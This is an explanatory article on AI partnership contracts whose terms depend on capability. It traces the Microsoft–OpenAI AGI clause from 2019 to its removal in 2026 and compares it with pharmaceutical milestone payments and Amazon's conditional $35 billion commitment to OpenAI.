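# Capability-contingent clauses in AI partnership contracts: why they are renegotiated away and how to write ones that last

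## What a capability-contingent clause is

A capability-contingent clause is a contract term that changes rights or payments when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. The best-known example was for years part of the contracts between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor and main cloud provider. Some of Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two companies dropped this "AGI clause" on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the word AGI, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*,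 and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, both took that phrase to mean that the clause was gone.

OpenAI gave simplicity and predictability as its reasons for deleting the AGI clause, which the two companies had kept for years. Those are real advantages, but they do not explain much, because removing conditions makes almost any contract simpler and more predictable, and companies in other industries still sign conditional contracts. Drug companies promise payments that fall due only if a regulator approves a drug, and investors promise money that a start-up receives only if it reaches a target. These contracts are similar enough to the AGI clause to be worth comparing with it, and there are far more of them.

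### Three kinds of contract

A licence is permission to use something another party owns, such as a patent or research. In the drug industry, a small company that has found a promising molecule often licenses it to a larger one that can afford the clinical trials. The larger company (the licensee) pays the owner (the licensor) a sum on signing and promises more when the project reaches certain milestones. Angelini and Waldron (2024), in *Negotiating Milestones in Pharma Licenses Requires Care*, list the usual ones: clinical trials and their results, regulatory filings and approvals, the product's launch, and sales above a set figure. For example, the licensee might owe a fixed sum when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug. Payments are staged this way because a drug becomes less likely to fail with every hurdle it clears, which makes the licence worth more. A request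 to start testing a drug in people therefore typically triggers a smaller payment than an application to sell it.

Buyers also use milestone payments when they acquire a whole company instead of licensing one drug. An earnout is the part of the price that the buyer pays later, and only if milestones are met. Former shareholders of a publicly traded company may instead receive a contingent value right, a security that pays out if the milestone is met. The law firm Freshfields, in *Milestone Payments In Life Sciences M&A And Licensing Transactions* (2022), describes milestones as a way to bridge disagreements about price. A seller who is sure the drug will work can accept payment that depends on it, and a doubtful buyer risks less.

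Venture investors do something similar with tranches, which are instalments of an investment. A group of investors might agree to put $20 million into a robotics start-up, paying $8 million at once and the remaining $12 million when a prototype passes a test. A much larger deal with this structure is partly public. In *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement with OpenAI dated 27 February, Amazon committed to buy just under $35 billion of OpenAI shares on top of an earlier $15 billion. Amazon could buy the later shares at any time, but it had to buy them if OpenAI gave notice that it was going public, or if what the letter calls the "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Unlike an ordinary venture investor, Amazon is also a supplier and commercial partner of OpenAI.

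An AI partnership contract can make the licence itself depend on capability. Under the version of the OpenAI–Microsoft contract announced in October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until a panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived or through 2030, whichever came first. With a drug milestone, the licensee usually pays more when the FDA approves the drug and gets something it can sell, whereas Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights when AGI arrived, just as the technology had presumably become most valuable.

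### The parts of a conditional clause

Conditional terms in all these contracts have six parts, although drafters sometimes leave one or two unwritten. One is the trigger, the event or finding that makes the term take effect. FDA approval is an example, and AGI was another. Freshfields advises negotiators to pick clear-cut events, such as the start of a trial, and to avoid wording like "successful completion", which invites an argument about what counts as success.

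Somebody then has to decide whether the trigger has occurred. For a drug approval, the FDA in effect decides, and it has no stake in the payment. According to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*, leaked documents showed that OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI under the earlier contract, even though OpenAI had money at stake. The October 2025 version kept OpenAI's declaration as the first step and added the expert panel to check it. The Amazon deal required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the Mandatory Funding Event. Its published text names no outside party to decide whether the event had happened, and it sends any lawsuit to the Delaware Court of Chancery.

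The trigger may take years to occur, and one party usually has much more influence than the other over whether it does. A licensee that has lost interest in a drug can understaff its development and never owe the approval payment. The conduct owed before the trigger is therefore a separate part of the clause. Contracts commonly cover it with an efforts clause, a promise to use, for example, "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestone. Freshfields describes two common ways to define that phrase, by comparing the company's effort with what it usually puts into similar products or with what a similar company would put in. The Amazon letter contains a narrow efforts clause. OpenAI promised commercially reasonable efforts to comply with its other obligations to Amazon and to deliver an officer's certificate to that effect. In the public text, it made no promise to work towards the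 Mandatory Funding Event itself.

The consequence is what changes once the trigger occurs. In a drug licence, it is usually one payment. For Amazon, it was the purchase of every remaining share five business days after it received OpenAI's notice. For Microsoft, it was several changes, including the end of its exclusive rights and of its share of OpenAI's revenue.

A deadline limits how long the condition can stay open, and its arrival can have the same effect as the trigger failing or as the trigger being met. Amazon's obligation was to lapse on 31 December 2028, so if the deadline had arrived first, Amazon would have owed no further money, just as if the trigger had failed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were to end after 2030 even if nobody ever built AGI, so there the deadline would have had the same effect as the trigger. Knowing that a clause has a deadline is therefore not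 enough to tell which party gains from delay. Freshfields also warns that when a drug company misses a deadline, the other side will search the record for any sign that it moved too slowly.

The last element is the amendment rule, which sets who must agree before the clause can change. Amazon and OpenAI could amend any term of their letter if both consented in writing, and they agreed that nobody else could enforce it, so the two companies could remove any condition by agreement. A waiver needs only one party, which decides not to insist on a condition that protects it. Amazon had to buy only if certain conditions were met, including that OpenAI was not bankrupt and had not agreed to sell itself, but Amazon could waive those conditions and go ahead with the purchase.

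### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if both parties know it, and verifiable if they could also prove it to a court or some other outsider. A party that knows the trigger has occurred but cannot prove it has a weak claim to whatever was promised.

Angelini and Waldron describe a case that shows the gap, although they do not use these terms. Suppose that a licensor is responsible for the FDA application and earns a payment when it files. It rushes out a poor application to collect the money, knowing that it will have to redo the work. The licensee's scientists can read the application and see that it is poor, so its quality is observable. But it would be hard to prove to a judge that the application was "substandard", since the licensor will have its own experts. Angelini and Waldron suggest tying the payment instead to the FDA's acceptance of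 the filing, which a single letter can prove.

However, the verifiable event is only a proxy for what the parties care about. Acceptance shows that an application met the FDA's filing requirements, not that the drug is good. Approval is a closer proxy, but Angelini and Waldron warn that approvals also differ. The FDA may require a further study after approval, which can cost the licensee millions of dollars and remove much of the value it expected.

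A capability trigger in an AI contract has the same problem, but more severely. Engineers at both companies might privately agree that a model had reached the level their contract describes, and a court might still be unable to tell, particularly if one company's lawyers argued that it had not. If the contract assigns the decision to an expert panel, the panel still has to make the difficult judgment of whether the model is AGI, but the court only has to determine whether the panel confirmed it, which it can do.

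### What can happen to a clause

Once the parties have signed, a conditional clause can meet six fates.

| Fate | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The trigger occurs and the consequence follows | The FDA approves the drug and the licensee pays |
| Missed | The deadline passes, or the project ends, before the trigger occurs | The licensee gives up on the drug and returns it to the licensor |
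| Disputed | The parties disagree about whether the trigger occurred, or whether one of them tried hard enough | The seller of a company accuses the buyer of neglecting its drug to avoid an earnout |
| Waived | One party stops insisting on a condition that protects it | Investors pay a tranche although the start-up fell short of its target |
| Rewritten | Both parties change the clause, but a condition remains | Microsoft and OpenAI keep AGI as a trigger in October 2025 and add an expert panel |
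| Removed | Both parties take the condition out | Microsoft and OpenAI fix revenue payments through 2030 whatever the technology does |

Milestone disputes are common enough to affect how lawyers draft contracts. Freshfields cites a study by SRS Acquiom, a firm that handles payments and claims after acquisitions, which found disputes in over 30% of private life-sciences acquisitions that used milestones between 2008 and 2019. Freshfields reports fewer disputes in licensing deals and offers two reasons. A licensor often sits on a joint committee and can see how its drug is progressing, while the former owners of an acquired company mostly cannot. A licensee that loses interest can also often hand the drug back, which may be safer than ending the programme and arguing over whether it was allowed to.

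Renegotiation means a change of terms that both parties agree to after signing, so it covers both rewriting a clause and removing it. Any count of what happens to these clauses has to separate the two, because they are evidence of different things. Parties who rewrite a clause still want something to depend on the trigger, but have found fault with the decider, the deadline or the size of the consequence. Parties who remove it no longer want anything to depend on the trigger, or don't want it enough to accept what keeping the clause would require. Microsoft and OpenAI did both within six months, rewriting their clause in October 2025 and removing it in April 2026. In February 2026, they issued a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, so a survey of AI contracts that month would have recorded the clause as rewritten and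 still in force.

Outsiders can struggle to tell what happened to a clause, as with Amazon's commitment to OpenAI. Amazon has paid the full $50 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites a *Financial Times* report of 31 July 2026. But Amazon was free to buy early, so outsiders can't tell from the payment alone whether the Mandatory Funding Event occurred, OpenAI gave notice of a public listing, or Amazon just wanted the shares.

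### Limits of the comparison

There are few AI contracts to study, and the parties have kept the most interesting parts private. Microsoft and OpenAI never disclosed their 2023 agreement, and the public learned how it defined AGI from a news report in December 2024. US securities rules allow much of this secrecy even when a company has to file a contract. A company may leave out terms that are not material and that it customarily treats as private (Skadden, 2024). Amazon relied on that rule when it filed its letter with OpenAI. The terms it left out as immaterial include the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, an event that could have obliged Amazon to spend nearly $35 billion within days.

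This event may not have been a capability. GeekWire reported speculation that it was AGI, but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Taken literally, the remark doesn't rule out AGI, because it concerns deals that stop at AGI, and in this deal AGI would have started a payment. The Amazon letter is good evidence of how an AI company drafts a conditional term, but much weaker evidence about capability-contingent clauses in particular.

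Drug contracts have gaps as well. The public version of Janssen Pharmaceutica and Pipeline Therapeutics' *License Agreement* (2023), for instance, omits certain terms because disclosing them would likely cause competitive harm. These gaps matter less because a reader who cannot see the size of an approval payment still knows what FDA approval is, who grants it and roughly what a company must do to get it. No public agency certifies that a model has become an AGI, so when the companies withhold their definition, outsiders have no official standard to use instead.

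## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

A lawsuit eventually made one version of the companies' definition public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, two of its leaders and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had given up its nonprofit mission to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was among the exhibits. The contract, described in a short Verge item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

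Those words do little harm in a charter, where nobody has to decide whether a particular system meets them, but Microsoft's access to new technology under the contract depended on that decision. The trial did not test the definition either. The judge told jurors that this was not a technical case, and The Information, a technology news outlet, observed that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but hardly discussed directly.

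### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion, in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison), so the licence's upper limit was public from the start. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the limit in court in May 2026, testifying that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

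The clause would take effect when OpenAI's board decided that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft had no seat on that board. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes its commercial rights becoming void, including its rights to models it was already selling. GeekWire, working from more than 200 documents in the Musk case, writes that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" and Nadella's testimony both fit GeekWire's narrower account better. Either way, the clause was a cliff, a design in which one trigger changes everything at once. Microsoft's access to new models would have stopped on the day OpenAI's board declared AGI, instead of shrinking in steps as the models improved.

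OpenAI placed two limits on investors in 2019: the AGI clause and a cap on their returns, which was meant to preserve the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was unimpressed by the cap and wrote in an internal email that July that it was larger than 90% of public companies. The other Microsoft emails from that summer that GeekWire describes are about Google's progress and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, not AGI. Microsoft's executives may have thought AGI too remote to worry about, but the emails are weak evidence for this because they come from exhibits that Musk's side chose to support a different argument.

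An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 also gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Microsoft could therefore stop OpenAI from reorganising. Neither this power nor the OpenAI board's power to end Microsoft's access to new technology mattered much until OpenAI wanted to reorganise.

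### 2023: AGI as a sum of money

Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. If press reports are right, the 2023 agreement changed the trigger. In December 2024, The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. By its account, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which came to about $100 billion. The AI news site The Decoder summarized the same report in *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. In that summary, the profit figure is an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

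This linked the two limits from 2019. Once OpenAI's systems could earn investors everything the cap allowed, Microsoft would lose its claim on whatever OpenAI built next. That makes some sense, because an investor who has been able to collect the whole agreed return has less reason to object when the licence ends.

The reported profit test is also probably only somewhat easier to prove in court than superiority to humans, because it depends on whether OpenAI's systems have the *ability* to generate the profits. An accountant can check profits already earned, but to find that a system could earn $100 billion, somebody has to forecast prices, costs and competition for years ahead, and two companies with opposite interests would produce very different forecasts.

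The $100 billion threshold may also have risen over time. GeekWire reported from the trial that Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected to the board a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. According to California Insider, that target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Four such increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test followed what investors could claim, as the reported wording implies, the threshold would have risen every year until OpenAI reached it. This is an inference, because no document made public so far shows that the two figures moved together.

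Reports conflict on what would happen at the trigger. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, even if it amounted to AGI. Nadella's testimony suggests otherwise, since it dates Microsoft's post-AGI rights to the 2025 restructuring. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous source, though the trial report refers only to Microsoft's "initial agreements," which may not cover 2023. Microsoft's conduct in 2025 also fits the testimony better, because guaranteed access until 2030 would have given it less reason to fight as hard as it did.

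The decision was still OpenAI's alone, and Fortune (2025) reported that people saw this as a possible way for the company to end or change Microsoft's rights.

### The dispute of 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure to become a more conventional company that could raise larger sums. It needed Microsoft's cooperation to do so. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions" covered the planned conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion closing by the end of 2025.

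In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed from the contract. OpenAI was also rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised by OODA Loop, gave some support to this worry, citing people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.

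This is odd if the 2023 test was as reported. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so on any natural reading it was years from $100 billion in profits. Perhaps Altman's confidence rested on the word "ability", which would have let the board count profits that OpenAI had not yet made. Perhaps the contract allowed a declaration on other grounds that the press did not report. Or perhaps the executives meant AGI in the ordinary sense and the threat was partly a negotiating position. Public sources don't settle the question. The companies' only joint comment was that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic.

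Microsoft had reason to worry under any of these readings. If the board had declared AGI too early, Microsoft could have sued, but it would have had to litigate an undisclosed test while OpenAI withheld its newest models. So even a weak declaration might have been useful to OpenAI.

The companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025. Their three-sentence joint statement (Microsoft, 2025) did not mention AGI. Court filings later showed that the memorandum included a 45-day timetable and a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, GeekWire reported. The two sides had started far apart on OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Each estimate presumably suited the bank's client, because Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim for ordinary equity, and a lower valuation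 meant a larger percentage was needed to cover that claim.

### October 2025: a panel and a date

The final agreement came on 28 October. Both companies posted the same text, with the AGI terms differing only in one verb ending. The next day, Microsoft (2025) attached the blog post as an exhibit to a securities filing, which gave shareholders no further detail.

OpenAI could no longer end any terms alone, because the new expert panel had to verify its declaration of AGI. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and the published terms gave Microsoft no way to ask for a finding without one. That gap was probably harmless while AGI mainly benefited OpenAI, because OpenAI then had a reason to start the process.

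Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, the most valuable thing the trigger had controlled, no longer depended on AGI. They now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not explain. Microsoft's exclusive licence and its access to research methods still depended on the trigger. OpenAI's application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which other companies' software calls its models) were also to be available only on Azure until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

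The wording is not quite consistent. For research and revenue, the companies named the panel's verification as the trigger, but for exclusivity they wrote only "until AGI". A lawyer could argue that exclusivity ended when OpenAI declared AGI, or even when AGI existed, without waiting for the panel. The contract may well resolve this ambiguity, since the blog post is a summary, but outsiders had only the summary, and investors in both companies were relying on it.

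The companies defined research narrowly, as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, including models meant only for internal use. They excluded model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. If AGI had been verified, Microsoft would have lost access to the methods OpenAI used to build its next system but kept its rights to the finished models for another few years.

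The companies disclosed less about the panel than about any other part of the agreement. They did not announce who would appoint the experts, how many there would be, what evidence OpenAI would have to show them or how long they could take, nor is it clear which definition of AGI the experts were to apply. Nadella testified that the restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. If the definition still depended on the maximum profit that early investors could claim, there was no longer a maximum to apply. The companies may have written a fixed figure into the new contract, or gone back to something like the 2019 wording. The February 2026 joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft called the definition unchanged, but neither company had published it.

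The panel almost certainly never ruled. It could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, which OpenAI had not done when the clause ended. It is unclear whether the companies had appointed any members, as their later joint announcements name none. On the day the clause ended, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) still described a finding by the panel as theoretical.

The agreement covered more than AGI. Microsoft got a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, down from the 32.5% in the memorandum because the SoftBank round had diluted it. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests that its earlier contracts had restricted this, though it faced limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to get there first. In return it consented to the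 conversion and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business. It also lost rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could now develop some products with third parties and sell the non-API ones through any cloud. Six days later it signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure's largest rival.

Both sides made major gains, but Microsoft got most of what it wanted on the AGI clause. According to the June reports, it had asked for the clause to be removed. Under the revised version, AGI could no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models before 2033.

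### April 2026: the clause goes

The October version lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued their joint statement that nothing had changed. In October the companies had written of "Azure API exclusivity", but in February they described Azure as the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs, which treat every request as new and keep no memory of earlier ones. They added that any stateless calls arising from a collaboration with Amazon would run on Azure. Amazon was to be the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The word "stateless" looks like an attempt to separate what Amazon could sell from what it could not.

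This did not last long. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to offer its products on AWS prompted the new talks because Microsoft feared the plan would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes in person over a few weeks. Foley recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but never took legal action.

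As far as the published terms indicate, the 27 April amendment removed the trigger, the panel and every consequence that depended on them. The table shows what changed for each side.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive; nothing made after AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
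| Microsoft's access to research methods | No separate term made public | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; APIs stay on Azure | Any cloud, though products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same, until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage, through 2030, with a total cap |
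| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | Unchanged | None |
| Microsoft's shareholding | Returns capped | About 27%, no cap | Still a major shareholder |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | Not covered here | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |

OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and any competitor can license the technology that was once exclusive to Microsoft. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, up to an unspecified cap.

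PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, puts the cap at $38 billion. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue, if the cap counts only payments from April 2026 onwards. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to the same research. If revenue stayed at that level, OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $22 billion by the end of 2030, without reaching the cap. The cap therefore limits OpenAI's payments only if its revenue grows quickly, as its investors expect.

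The change to the revenue share removed both a risk and a possible gain for Microsoft. Under the October terms, the payments could have stopped early if the panel verified AGI in, say, 2027, or continued well past 2030 if it never did. Microsoft now knows when the payments end and the most they can total. Field points out that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. OpenAI also no longer has a contractual reason to make that announcement.

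### Which explanation fits the dates

People usually blame the clause's failure on its vague definition of AGI. Neither chief executive thought much of the term by 2025. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, The Decoder notes, and Nadella had been dismissive of AGI milestones in a podcast in February. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. Anyone relying on a contract with a supplier that defines its goals this loosely should want a more precise trigger.

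The vague definition of AGI explains why the clause worried Microsoft, and reports that it feared a premature declaration support this. Vagueness does not explain why the companies changed the contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026, because the definition had been just as vague since 2019. Microsoft signed it that year and then invested another $12 billion. In the October 2025 renegotiation, the companies changed who decided whether AGI had been reached and what followed from that decision, but by their own account in February 2026, they left the definition unchanged.

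Bargaining power does explain the October 2025 change, and the evidence for this is unusually good. A Microsoft executive testified to the veto, court filings show that the SoftBank money depended on a year-end deadline, and press reports from June describe Microsoft withholding consent to get the clause removed. Four months later Microsoft consented, and the clause lost its main effect. Only the evidence of motive is weak, because it comes from anonymous sources. Microsoft might instead have been holding out for a larger stake or a bigger Azure commitment, which it was negotiating at the same time.

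The same explanation accounts for much less of what happened in April 2026. By then Microsoft had used its veto, and OpenAI had its new structure and several other suppliers. Microsoft could still bargain with the Azure API terms and the threat of a lawsuit over them. But OpenAI had options it had lacked a year earlier, and Microsoft's cloud business depended on OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or roughly $280 billion. Suing a customer of that size to enforce the API terms would have been expensive.

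OpenAI's need to sell through other clouds is the explanation that best fits the April amendment. The Amazon partnership came in February, the reported objection and the talks followed, and the amendment's main concession was what OpenAI needed for Amazon. But this need does little to explain the change to the AGI terms, because OpenAI could have won the right to sell on AWS and still kept a revenue share that ended when the panel verified AGI.

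The October terms suggest why the clause was dropped at the same time. Under those terms, AGI could end exclusivity, the revenue share and access to research methods. The cloud dispute forced the companies to give up exclusivity, and they then gave the revenue share a fixed end date. That left only the research term, which was due to expire after 2030 anyway and which the April announcement does not mention. Keeping a panel of experts on call to decide a very hard question would not have been worth the money when only a few years' access to confidential methods depended on the answer. This explanation is an inference from the published terms, because neither company has described the negotiations, but it does not require a hidden motive or that either side won an argument about AGI in April 2026.

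Microsoft's 27% stake probably also made the clause easier to give up. In 2019 the clause and the cap together kept most of the gains from AGI away from investors. After October 2025 the cap was gone and Microsoft held ordinary equity, so it would profit from AGI through its shares whatever happened to its licence. Microsoft was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had released its own image and transcription models earlier in April, and an analyst quoted by Foley noted that it was working with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Another analyst quoted by Foley thought the looser deal would help with regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

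The argument that a planned share listing motivated the amendment rests mostly on the order of events. The Decoder described the 2025 restructuring as preparation for a possible listing, and *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI has named its close ties with Microsoft as a risk to its business. On 8 June 2026, six weeks after the amendment, news came that OpenAI had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, though it had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). PitchBook's analysts call the cap on the revenue share the most important financial event before the listing.

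A prospective shareholder can value a payment of 20% up to a fixed total, but nobody can confidently value one that ends when an unnamed panel applies an unpublished definition. OpenAI, six weeks from submitting an S-1, had surely thought about this, and it may be why the companies chose to fix the revenue share in April 2026. But the companies gave only simplicity, flexibility and certainty as their reasons, and no public testimony or filing so far ties the amendment to the listing. OpenAI would have needed Amazon's customers then even if it had planned to stay private.

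## Conditional terms in other AI deals

Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI, which unsettled Microsoft, also had a milestone, an undisclosed event that could oblige Amazon to invest the last $35 billion. Amazon paid the whole sum within about five months, probably without anyone having to rule on the milestone. This counts against the view that conditions like this usually end as Microsoft's did, with the parties renegotiating to rewrite or remove them.

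### What the $35 billion depended on

Reports of an AGI trigger came before the contract was signed. On 25 February The Information, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives, wrote that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) repeated the report but cautioned that the parties were still negotiating. They signed two days later.

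Two later descriptions narrow down the redacted "Mandatory Funding Event" a little. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice to shareholders that accompanied the letter, states that Amazon would have to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones". The event was therefore something OpenAI had to achieve, not a market change or a decision by Amazon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called the alternative to a listing a "technological milestone". The most natural reading is a capability trigger, but the milestone could also be a product launch or a test score well short of AGI, and the press accounts may share the same few sources.

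The companies' timetable is another clue. OpenAI (2026) announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", although the letter allowed until the end of 2028. So the companies had a modest milestone in mind, expected a listing soon, or thought AGI was close. Altman thought AGI was close. In an interview on the day of signing, transcribed in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), he was asked whether the new deals had AGI "term limits" like Microsoft's. He said OpenAI was not signing deals that stop at AGI because "we think it's like a near term thing now".

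That reason partly explains why the Microsoft design has not spread. In 2019, when AGI looked remote, Microsoft gave up little by accepting a licence that ended at AGI. By 2026, an investor asked for tens of billions of dollars would be unlikely to accept rights that its supplier expected to end soon. A condition that triggers a payment doesn't have this problem, and may be easier to sell when the milestone looks near.

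OpenAI had a conflict of interest under the Amazon letter, as its board did under the AGI clause, because it gave the notice and would receive the money. If Amazon had refused to pay, OpenAI could have asked the Delaware court to order the purchase, and the court would have had to interpret the secret definition. But a doubtful notice would have hurt Amazon much less than a doubtful declaration of AGI would have hurt Microsoft. Amazon would have lost the chance to wait, but it would have received shares at the agreed price of about $688 each, the same as it paid for the first $15 billion. Microsoft would have lost access to new technology and received nothing in return.

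### How Amazon came to pay

According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which draws on Amazon's securities filing of 31 July, Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public by then. Amazon did not say why it paid.

The size of Amazon's second payment suggests that it was voluntary. Under Amazon's letter, either kind of notice obliged the company to buy all the remaining shares, and only a voluntary purchase could be for "all or any portion" of them. Amazon bought about two-fifths of the shares in the second quarter. The purchase may still have been compulsory if the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first, for example because a regulator had not yet approved the rest. Amazon also redacted the end of the sentence that creates the obligation,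 and the missing text might limit the amount it had to buy.

The last payment is harder to interpret because it covered the whole remaining amount. A listing notice alone can't explain it, since Amazon's money would have fallen due no earlier than five business days after OpenAI *publicly* filed its S-1. The confidential submission reported in June did not meet that condition.

Press reporting also suggests that Amazon chose to pay. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relays a Financial Times report of 1 August that OpenAI had neither gone public nor achieved the technological breakthrough when Amazon paid. According to the same account, Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The securities filings do not show whether OpenAI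 met a milestone or Amazon chose to pay without one, though the second seems more likely.

Amazon chose to pay even though it had the right to buy at a fixed price until the end of 2028, and a buyer in that position can usually gain by waiting to see how the company does. But Amazon was also OpenAI's supplier, and OpenAI needed cash to meet its new commitment to spend a further $100 billion with AWS over eight years. Amazon also wanted to offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and on 28 April, the day after Microsoft gave up exclusivity, it announced that it would (Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026)).

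The letter had tied the money to that business from the start. The $35 billion commitment would end if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended. That agreement is not public, so, as GeekWire pointed out, outsiders can't know what could end it. Amazon also redacted two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", along with a "Specified Event" that could suspend its duty to buy until the event was over. That event could be a lawsuit from Microsoft, but many other things would also fit the description.

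These links strengthen the case that OpenAI's need to sell through Amazon drove the April amendment with Microsoft. If Microsoft had forced OpenAI out of the Amazon collaboration, OpenAI could have lost its claim to $35 billion as well as a new sales channel.

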